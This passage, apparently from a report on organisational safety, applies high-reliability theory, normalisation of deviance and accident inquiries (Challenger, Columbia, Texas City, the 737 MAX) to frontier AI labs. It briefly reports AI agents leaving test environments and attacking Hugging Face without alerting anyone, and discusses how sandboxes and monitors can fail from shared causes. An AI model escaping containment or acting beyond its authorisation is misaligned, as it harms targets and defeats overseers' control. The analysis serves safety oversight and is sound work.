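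The ships achieved this with very inexperienced people. Nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues credited a core of long-serving petty officers, who carried knowledge from ship to ship, and constant training, in which almost everyone both taught and learned. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by only two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

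These observations count against the fourth step of Perrow's argument. A carrier seemed able to combine central control with local judgement by switching between them as the pace changed, as in the flexible culture Reason described.

### Five principles, on a flight deck and in a lab

In 1999 the organisational researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld distilled the earlier work into five habits, which they together called collective mindfulness. Weick had worked with the Berkeley group. According to Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, which summarises the paper, they were also answering Perrow. They argued that the two dangerous properties are not fixed, because people who pay this kind of attention understand a complex system better and can interrupt a failure before it spreads.

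| Principle | Practice on a carrier | Nearest counterpart in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | A sailor receives a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although his report grounds every aircraft | An engineer receives thanks for reporting her own faulty network setting, although her report halts every team's tests |
| Reluctance to simplify | New officers question standard procedures, and long-serving petty officers defend them | Someone from another team has to propose a rival explanation before responders close an alert |
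| Sensitivity to operations | Up to a dozen people listen as crews set the arresting gear | A named person follows each live test and sees both the network alerts and the agents' reasoning |
| Commitment to resilience | Officers learn several jobs besides their own and can take them over in an emergency | Safety researchers practise shutting down systems that infrastructure staff normally run |
| Deference to expertise | The lowest-ranked sailor on deck can suspend flights | Whoever first sees that a run has gone wrong can stop it, whatever her rank |

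Weick and colleagues originally called the last principle, deference to expertise, "underspecification of structures". It is probably the easiest to copy, since a lab can quickly write it into its decision rights. Sensitivity to operations is the hardest, because it depends on knowing what normal operation looks like. Listeners on an aircraft carrier know how a correct landing sounds, but nobody has yet seen how a new model normally behaves in a new test.

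The principles can also have different effects in the same incident. At OpenAI, deference to expertise alone would have left the decision of 27 June with the same responders, who let the test run. Reluctance to simplify would have been more likely to change that decision, because an outsider might have asked whether the suspicious traffic was only part of a hacking test.

### Whether the carriers were a fair test

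Dulac and colleagues object that the Berkeley group studied organisations that were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become safer by reducing its complexity and coupling. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or divert the plane. If these systems are simple and have slack, their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory and is not evidence against his pessimism about complex, tightly coupled systems.

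Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte against the Berkeley group. He and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it. At any time, NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that allowed the Shuttle to fly with problems that were not fully resolved. After two decades, engineers still did not fully understand why foam came off the fuel tank at launch. Frontier AI labs also have an incomplete understanding of their systems, which makes them much more like the Shuttle programme than an aircraft carrier.

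The sailor's power to stop flights also does not show that an organisation can improvise locally and obey centrally at the same time. He can only stop an operation, never start or change one, and the conditions for doing so are simple. He is carrying out a single rehearsed action that the centre has authorised in advance. In systems with many hidden connections, people who improvise separately can make things worse, as happened before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, when the decisions of designers, harbour planners and crew combined dangerously. Even this limited power to stop is encouraging for a lab, because stopping is nearly always the safe direction there and the lab can give everyone that power without asking them to understand the whole system.

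Rochlin and colleagues described carriers as less stable than their critics allow. No two carriers were quite alike, crews had to learn each one by trial and error, and probably no one in the Navy knew every task on board. A ship had to rebuild its working routines from scratch about every eighteen months. This reasonably answers the critics' objection about stability for people and procedures, but not for technology. The Navy took decades to absorb jets and angled decks, whereas a lab's models change several times a year.

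Dulac and colleagues argue that combat conditions undermine reliable habits, but one of their two examples does not fit. The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during an exercise. Rochlin and colleagues say a possible reason was the difficulty of the exercise, which combined elements of two that were usually held separately. The grounding is still a problem for the Berkeley group, since the *Enterprise* was one of the two ships it used as models.

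The lack of a comparison group is an even more basic problem. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still begins by picking organisations that the researchers already consider highly reliable. If carriers with poor records also let junior sailors stop flights, the practice cannot explain the good records. Roberts retells an army story, probably invented, about a gun crew just before the Second World War. One soldier always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. A researcher trying to explain why a gun crew performed well could easily have listed the soldier's stance as a reason.

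The high-reliability label can also become circular. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* sank a Japanese fisheries training vessel. An article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) described the submarine's culture as going from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organisation can lose the label that fast, the label describes its record so far and is little help in predicting the next accident.

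Perrow also accused the Berkeley researchers of having "gone native" and lost their objectivity by living so close to the crews. Bourrier replies that Perrow and other critics relied mostly on documents written after things went wrong, which leave out the small adjustments that keep an ordinary day safe. She compared several nuclear plants herself, found that workers departed from the rules often at some and rarely at others, and traced the difference partly to how each plant was organised. The carrier study lacked this kind of comparison, although Bourrier compared rule-bending, not accidents.

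La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals and said that his group's work could be read as a continuation of Perrow's. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because the carrier studies then show what careful organisations do and leave open whether care is enough to prevent disaster in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

### Sagan's near misses with nuclear weapons

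In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a harder test than a peacetime aircraft carrier, because the military had to keep the weapons ready for instant use while preventing any from going off by mistake. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a "hidden history of frightening 'close calls' to disaster", although the record had looked excellent from outside.

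One near miss came on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a human intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for interceptors with nuclear weapons to take off. The aircraft were starting to move when an officer drove out to stop them. This unforeseen interaction between a precaution against saboteurs and faulty wiring is just the kind Perrow had in mind.

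In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near the US base at Thule in Greenland. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day. The Air Force had kept a bomber circling over Thule so that it could check whether the base's missile-warning radar had survived if contact was lost. Sagan noticed that if the crash had set off a nuclear explosion near the base, the Air Force would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as it would in a Soviet attack.

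A third accident illustrates the conflict between local judgement and central control. In 1980 a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet and punctured a Titan II missile, which released its fuel. Sagan recounts in *On the Brink* (The American Scholar) that the local commander wanted to open the silo and let the vapour out. Headquarters overruled him because it feared that an explosion would throw the warhead out through the open hatch. When a mechanic inside later switched on a fan, a spark ignited the fuel, and the explosion threw the warhead out through the closed nine-ton hatch. The mechanic died, but the warhead did not detonate.

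Sagan also observed that extra checks can make each checker less careful. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing they were conventional weapons. Everyone had assumed somebody else would check. The bomber stood on runways at bases in both states for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that no US nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Sagan largely accepted the point. In a passage from his book, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he judged that the military had performed less well than the public knew, but still "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Because he looked for close calls, his cases cannot show how often they happened. But they show that an organisation with a clean public record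 can have had several near disasters, which matters because the Berkeley group had chosen its organisations by their records.

Sagan also argued that adding guards at nuclear plants might make them less secure. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit, as might extra safeguards in general.

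### What shared causes do to several barriers

Most dangerous industries rely on defence in depth, which means putting several barriers, each meant to fail independently, between a hazard and harm. Suppose a lab runs its agents in a sandbox, uses a monitor to read their reasoning, and has an engineer review their network traffic. Suppose also that each barrier fails once in every 100 dangerous events. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

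Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once. This cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent, and they defeat all three barriers with a probability of 0.009 cubed, less than one in a million. The total probability that all three fail is still about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent.

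A fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely change this result. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, and would cut the chance of total failure to about one in 10,000. The lab would otherwise have to make all three barriers ten times as reliable to get the same gain. A tenth is only an illustration, and the true fraction for any lab's safeguards is unknown.

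Separate failures can share a mundane cause. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three of its separate engines because mechanics had made the same maintenance mistake on each, leaving the sealing rings off the newly fitted oil plugs. In a lab, the common cause might be one administrator account that controls both the sandbox and the monitor, or a monitor that uses the same model as the agents and has the same blind spots. A shared belief can also be the cause. If everyone expects to see hacking during a hacking test, an automatic alert, an engineer's review and a manager's approval may all fail for the same reason.

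A lab can therefore learn more by working out, for each pair of barriers, what single event would defeat both than by counting its barriers. It can do this without settling the dispute between Perrow and his critics, and it is easier than changing how several thousand people think.

### Whether the lessons transfer to AI labs

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, was early in arguing that people and AI systems in high-risk work should together form a high-reliability organisation. The AI systems should monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and identify problems they should pass to a human. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety later recommended that AI developers adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations.

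Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. His example was face recognition software, which police in South Wales had used in 15 deployments, correctly identifying 234 wanted people and receiving 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm might use the software safely, but an officer whose body camera ran it during a gunfight could not. The same rule would serve a lab well, because it would limit tests by what staff can oversee as well as by what the model can do.

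His proposal that AI systems should watch the human team for complacency and overconfidence, with the power to halt operations, is less convincing now, because none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a person. A lab would need much better evidence about a model before relying on it to police staff.

There are several reasons to doubt that the habits will carry over to AI labs. A carrier's crew agrees about the dangers and is directly exposed to them, whereas people at an AI lab disagree about whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and the victims of one might be strangers. Dangerous industries also build their cultures around routines such as checklists and drills. Aircraft land on a carrier 8,000 to 10,000 times in one deployment, so its crew constantly practises the task that could go wrong, but most of the severe accidents that worry AI researchers have never happened.

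Labs also took their norms from academic research, which values openness and seldom expects its own work to cause harm, and from start-ups, which value speed. They are under less pressure to prioritise safety than airlines or nuclear operators, which know that serious safety problems will halt their work. Bourrier stresses that outside demand for failure-free operation was part of the definition in the original theory, which companies that admire the five principles tend to forget.

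The lack of routines is the easiest of these problems to work on. Labs often grant network access, close alerts and restart tests after an outage, and staff can practise each of these tasks. Giving safety priority is the hardest, because competitors may carry on when a lab stops, and training will not change that. A lab that only imports checklists may even do harm, because staff who find the steps pointless will start to skip them, and skipping steps will come to seem normal.

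Chip design companies may be a better model than aircraft carriers for the research side of a lab. They make something new each time, and a serious flaw can cost them a lot of money. Many employ a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find faults before release. Such a team doesn't need a stable routine to be useful, but it looks for faults in the product, not for dangers in how the company works.

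Changing an organisation's culture also takes years. In 1987 the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large carrier, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated that its navy would need at least several training cycles, of two or three years each, before it began to approach Western levels of activity. One group of Iowa hospitals reported a large fall in serious errors, but only after about eight years of work. The time needed can vary. US carriers trained new crews much faster than that, but they had experienced petty officers to teach them, and a fast-growing lab may have more newcomers than veterans. If a lab needs even half as long as the hospitals did, it will replace its models many times before its culture has changed. A lab can give everyone the power to stop a run, and set up barriers that do not share a cause of failure, long before then.

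## What accident inquiries found about organisations

American inquiries into two space shuttle accidents, a refinery explosion and two airliner crashes all found that people inside the organisations had seen signs of trouble beforehand.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in a booster rocket. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault back through nine years of tests, memos and flight reviews.

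The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the same decisions and coined the term normalisation of deviance for the gradual acceptance of such warning signs. The O-ring problem went through five stages:

1. The design allowed for no damage at all. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that it mattered.
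2. Damage appeared, and the shuttle came home. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.
3. Engineers turned survival into a limit. By March 1984 they had calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA accepted erosion as a flight risk on a margin of about 5%.
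4. Worse damage did not stop the flights. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than anyone had predicted. NASA imposed a formal bar on launching that July, and the booster manager waived it six times in a row without the knowledge of the two management levels above him.
5. The problem left the books. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the item in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. The engineer who had proposed this explained, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's records showed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which its managers later called a clerical error.

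The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of past flights to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings caused so little alarm. Some were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one. Others seemed weak, such as severe damage after record cold, because nobody expected such cold again. In time the warnings became routine, and staff took damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. They also believed they had done all they could because they had followed every procedure.

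Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way divided work and shortened reports hide a problem's seriousness from those in charge, even though no one is concealing it. After what was then the coldest launch, in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature. By the top-level review, the analysis had shrunk to a single chart that left out temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because a second ring provided a back-up. But NASA had formally concluded in 1982 that the second ring was not a reliable back-up.

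Vaughan's account fits the managers better than it fits some of the engineers. One of those engineers, himself a manager at Thiokol, opened an October 1985 report on the seals with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. He no longer saw the damage as normal. Explaining why people like him did not prevail requires looking at what their superiors asked them to prove.

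### How the burden of proof reversed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA managers by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers left the line to confer. According to the Presidential Commission, a senior executive asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers voted without the engineers, then returned to the call and recommended launching.

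NASA normally required its contractors to show that a flight was safe. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers instead had to show that it was unsafe, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, admitted that he had no data to quantify his worry. The evidence was too limited to prove either case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument.

The next morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that ice on the launch pad was harmless. Under the usual rule, that would have been reason enough to wait. But Rockwell's representatives never used the words "no-go", and NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take their answer as an objection.

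Better data on the seals were available. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no pattern by temperature. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose the dividing line afterwards, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A lab would make the same mistake if it studied a model's strange behaviour using only the runs in which something went wrong.

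Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and struck its wing. The orbiter broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, and seven more astronauts died. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited foam strikes, but NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem and class them as "in-family", meaning within past experience. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for corrective action until after *Columbia*'s flight.

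During that flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which only the pictures could have established. The engineers relied instead on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

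Nobody can prove that a shuttle or a frontier model is safe, so a lab that always demanded proof would never run anything. A lab can follow a narrower rule, under which work stops when something falls outside past experience and resumes only when someone can explain it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works this way.

### Why the reforms after *Challenger* did not last

The commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but each space centre's safety staff still reported to that centre's director and got their funding from the programmes they checked. In the decade before the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut its own safety staff, assuming contractors would take over the work.

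Vaughan partly attributes the Columbia accident to how the Rogers Commission had explained the Challenger accident. The commission treated Challenger mainly as a failure of communication by particular managers, so NASA moved or retired those managers and rewrote its procedures. The commission did not address NASA's culture or the role of the White House and Congress, which set the agency's budget. In 2003, the Columbia board therefore recommended an engineering authority that had no responsibility for schedule or cost, was funded directly by headquarters, and had the sole power to grant exceptions to technical standards. The equivalent questions for an AI lab are who funds its safety team and who can approve exceptions to its safety standards.

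Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. The board's agreement with her is therefore weaker support for her theory than it appears. The dates, measurements and testimony do not depend on her theory, but the interpretation is not independent of her.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

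*Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the first 24 had all returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked how much confidence that record justified. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

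If every flight has the same chance p of ending in loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest loss rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
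| 12% (upper limit) | 5% |

The 24 safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they were almost no evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. To support the managers' figure at the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take some 820 years at one a day. Even the 87 safe missions between the two accidents, taken alone, were consistent with a loss rate of up to 3.4%. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

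Feynman had better evidence than the unbroken run. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, and Feynman judged that with special care a failure rate a little below 1 in 100 might be achievable. The damaged seals were also evidence, but officials had misread them. When gas burned a third of the way through a ring, they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. Even though the bridge is still standing, the crack shows that its design has failed and that it has no safety factor.

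The same calculation applies to AI labs. If a lab has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 14% per release, at 95% confidence. Even that limit is too low, because the calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, and each new model can do things that its predecessors could not. If only the last three models were capable of causing a catastrophe, only those three count as trials, and the upper limit rises to 63%.

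Months of uneventful use by millions of people are good evidence about ordinary use of a model, and a lab's safeguards may improve along with its models. But that record is weak evidence about the next model, or about models still in testing. A count of releases would have left out the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### A refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. In most previous start-ups, the liquid in the tower had also risen too high. BP had not investigated these events.

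Managers had been watching the refinery's injury rate, which in 2004 was among the lowest in its history, even though three workers died in accidents there that year. The rate counts injuries per hour worked, and most injuries are slips, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves. Preventing an explosion, known as process safety, depends on things like working level gauges and vents that lead somewhere safe. A separate panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe.

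The injury figures were accurate but measured the wrong hazard. A lab could make the same mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. That rate may fall every month while agents find more ways out of the test environments. High liquid levels would have been a better measure at Texas City because they were one of the steps that led to the explosion. The closest equivalents in a lab are unexplained network connections, overdue repairs and waivers of its own rules.

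### Oversight by the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how MCAS gained that power. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old airframe, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for a new aircraft, and added MCAS to correct the handling. The software began with a minor role. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time.

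The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have been an independent check, but Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Authorised representatives at Boeing knew about the test and did not tell the FAA. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

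The FAA's specific failure was to depend on Boeing to tell it when the design had become more dangerous. Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Some delegation is also hard to avoid when manufacturers employ most of the experts, as AI labs do in their field. But an overseer who delegates the analysis still needs an independent way to learn about changes.

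### Why work drifts towards the edge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a general mechanism for such accidents in 1997. He pictured an organisation's ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes broke, beyond the second the workload becomes more than staff will bear, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to move work away from the first boundary, and staff find easier methods to move it away from the second, but both pressures push it towards the third.

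People feel the first two boundaries every day, in budgets and in tiredness, but they may not notice the third until they cross it. Defence in depth makes the third even harder to see, because when an engineer skips a check, the other barriers hold and nothing happens. She cannot know that colleagues elsewhere have been skipping theirs. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Rasmussen's observation that such an accident is often just "waiting for its release". Rasmussen considered the drift predictable, and therefore manageable. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary only while they last, so he preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

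Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, extended the model in *Drift into Failure* by following the steps over time. Each small change becomes the standard for judging the next, and the bodies that should prevent the drift often approve it. One of his examples is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after a screw in its tail mechanism wore out. The interval for greasing the screw had grown from about 300 flight hours to 2,550, in steps that each looked small compared with the one before. A lab could drift similarly by granting one test environment an exception to its network rules, then copying that environment for the next ten tests.

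The drift model is easy to fit to almost any accident, because every organisation faces pressure on costs and workload. It does not predict how fast an organisation will drift or when it will become unsafe. Drift is also not inevitable, since airlines have competed on price for decades while their accident rate has fallen. The model is most useful as a reason to review the whole series of exceptions together, because a reviewer who sees only the latest one will usually find it reasonable.

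### The organisations that drifted without harm

Inquiries start from disasters, so a habit that most organisations share can look like a cause. If 90 of every 100 companies let their standards slip, and this had no effect on disasters, investigators would still find slipping standards in nine out of ten disasters.

Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, and found the same decline in standards. The civil aviation rule counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely. So the decline was not limited to the boosters, and it did not always end in disaster.

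NASA also grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over faults such as bad wiring that could clearly destroy a shuttle. The same people, under the same schedule, kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. This suggests that schedule pressure does the most damage when a warning is open to interpretation, as odd behaviour by an AI model usually is.

Investigators also know which faults led to the accident. Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette, but the 2003 board objected that a roulette player knows he may die, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and thought each decision correct. The shuttle had many faults on every mission, so a manager in 1985 had to pick out the memos about O-rings from warnings about everything else, while an investigator can go straight to them. Inquiries are therefore much better at showing how people came to accept a danger than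 at estimating how often such acceptance ends in disaster.

### The same mechanisms in AI labs

Barkett and colleagues compared *Challenger* and the 737 MAX with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and identified four mechanisms that they also see in AI development.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI | Their remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Rivalry between labs, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles | A safety team outside the management chain that ships models, with power to halt a release |
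| False assurance from success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | People treat good test scores and quiet releases as proof of safety | Fresh safety evidence for each more capable model; an exercise in which staff imagine a failure and work backwards |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled oddities informally | Researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases | Written replies to objections; anonymous, no-fault incident reports |
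| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's analysis | Labs write, run and enforce their own safety tests | Outside evaluators who do not depend on labs for money or access |

They concede that the evidence is "consistent with" normalisation in AI labs but does not prove it. A lab that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose to tell these apart by checking whether successive revisions came after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after moves by competitors, which would suggest slipping standards. They acknowledge that a model's faults are harder to measure than an eroded O-ring, that labs discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that they do not clearly separate companies from governments in their argument.

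The four mechanisms are not equally well supported. Structural secrecy now has a documented case at OpenAI, whose leaders did not learn in time what two groups of their own staff had seen. The claim that cautious people at labs now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA, rests mostly on theoretical work about AI races, not on records of actual decisions. The term "erosion" does not fit AI oversight well, because most of that oversight has yet to be built. The remedies are sensible, but the first closely resembles the safety office that the 1986 commission recommended, which NASA set up without the authority it needed.

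Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues suggest that such remedies fail because engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system to be installed. A lab might, for example, appoint an official critic to every release meeting, but experiments with teams have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. A junior employee's objection will stop a launch only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss in such cases.

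Their best example comes from the technology industry, where many companies that run large online services set an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but each override requires a written review. Introducing a rule can therefore help, despite Kroll and colleagues' warning. This one works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

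Companies can set such a budget because outages are frequent and easy to measure. A lab cannot wait for catastrophes to use up a budget, so it would have to tie the commitment to an earlier event, such as an agent leaving its test environment by a route nobody can explain.

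## What staff surveys and error reports can measure

An inquiry begins only after an accident. To find trouble earlier, companies survey their staff about safety climate and count the errors and near misses that staff report. Safety climate surveys are common in dangerous industries. *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, reports that 78% of the organisations that answered its 2012–13 questionnaire ran such surveys.

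### How a climate survey works

A safety climate survey usually asks respondents how strongly they agree with a series of statements. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes one that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body, sent in the summer of 2010 to random samples of staff at 63 of the country's 65 nuclear plant sites. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or said that they did not know. One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals." Another was that, if they made a mistake, they were "not afraid to report it" to their supervisor.

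The researchers started with 110 statements and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer similarly. They dropped 50 that confused respondents, repeated other statements or had little to do with the rest. The remaining 60 formed nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. About 46 people responded per site, and the average of their answers was the site's score. That average means little if colleagues see their workplace in completely different ways, so the researchers also checked that sites differed by more than chance would explain.

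The overall average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Nobody has established what score counts as healthy, so a score is useful only for comparing sites or following one site over time.

Survey statements about the respondent's own attitude were nearly useless. Those about personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relation to the plants' performance, probably because almost everyone readily agrees with them. A lab would learn more by asking engineers whether their manager has ever delayed a launch over a safety concern.

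Low response rates can make a survey's results unreliable. The National Academies committee reported that the US aviation regulator's safety office got answers from 30% of its staff in 2022 and 37% in 2023, although the second survey took less than eight minutes on average and was run by a neutral outsider. The US nuclear regulator gets responses from 70% or more of its staff. If 37% of a lab's staff respond and 80% of those say they can raise concerns freely, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Staff who distrust management have the most reason not to respond.

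For the same reason, an open online poll of AI lab staff or interviews with former staff can uncover a serious problem but cannot show how common it is. A representative survey would need a random sample of staff and contractors from each lab, a high response rate, and an outside body to hold the answers.

### Whether scores are linked to injuries

Several meta-analyses have pooled the results of many surveys. The British psychologist Sharon Clarke published one in 2006. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) followed. A negative correlation in these studies means that workplaces with better safety climate scores had fewer accidents or injuries.

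| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Correlation with accidents or injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 25 that counted accidents before the survey | −0.22 |
| Clarke | 6 that counted accidents after the survey | −0.33 or −0.35 (later papers differ) |
| Christian and colleagues | 6 that averaged the views of a group or organisation | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | 11 that averaged the views of a group or organisation | −0.24 |

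These figures include an upward correction for imprecise measurement. A larger meta-analysis by Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) covered 203 samples and about 186,000 workers, but addressed a broader question. Of the job resources they examined, a supportive environment, which includes good leadership and safety climate, most consistently explained burnout, engagement and safety outcomes across industries.

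Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so a typical correlation of −0.3 corresponds to 9% of the variation in injuries. The other 91% goes with other factors, such as the hazards of the work, the equipment and luck. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of workplaces with below-average climate scores would have above-average injury rates, compared with about 40% of those with above-average scores. A company with hundreds of sites could use this difference to decide where to send inspectors, but it is far too small to show whether a single lab is safe.

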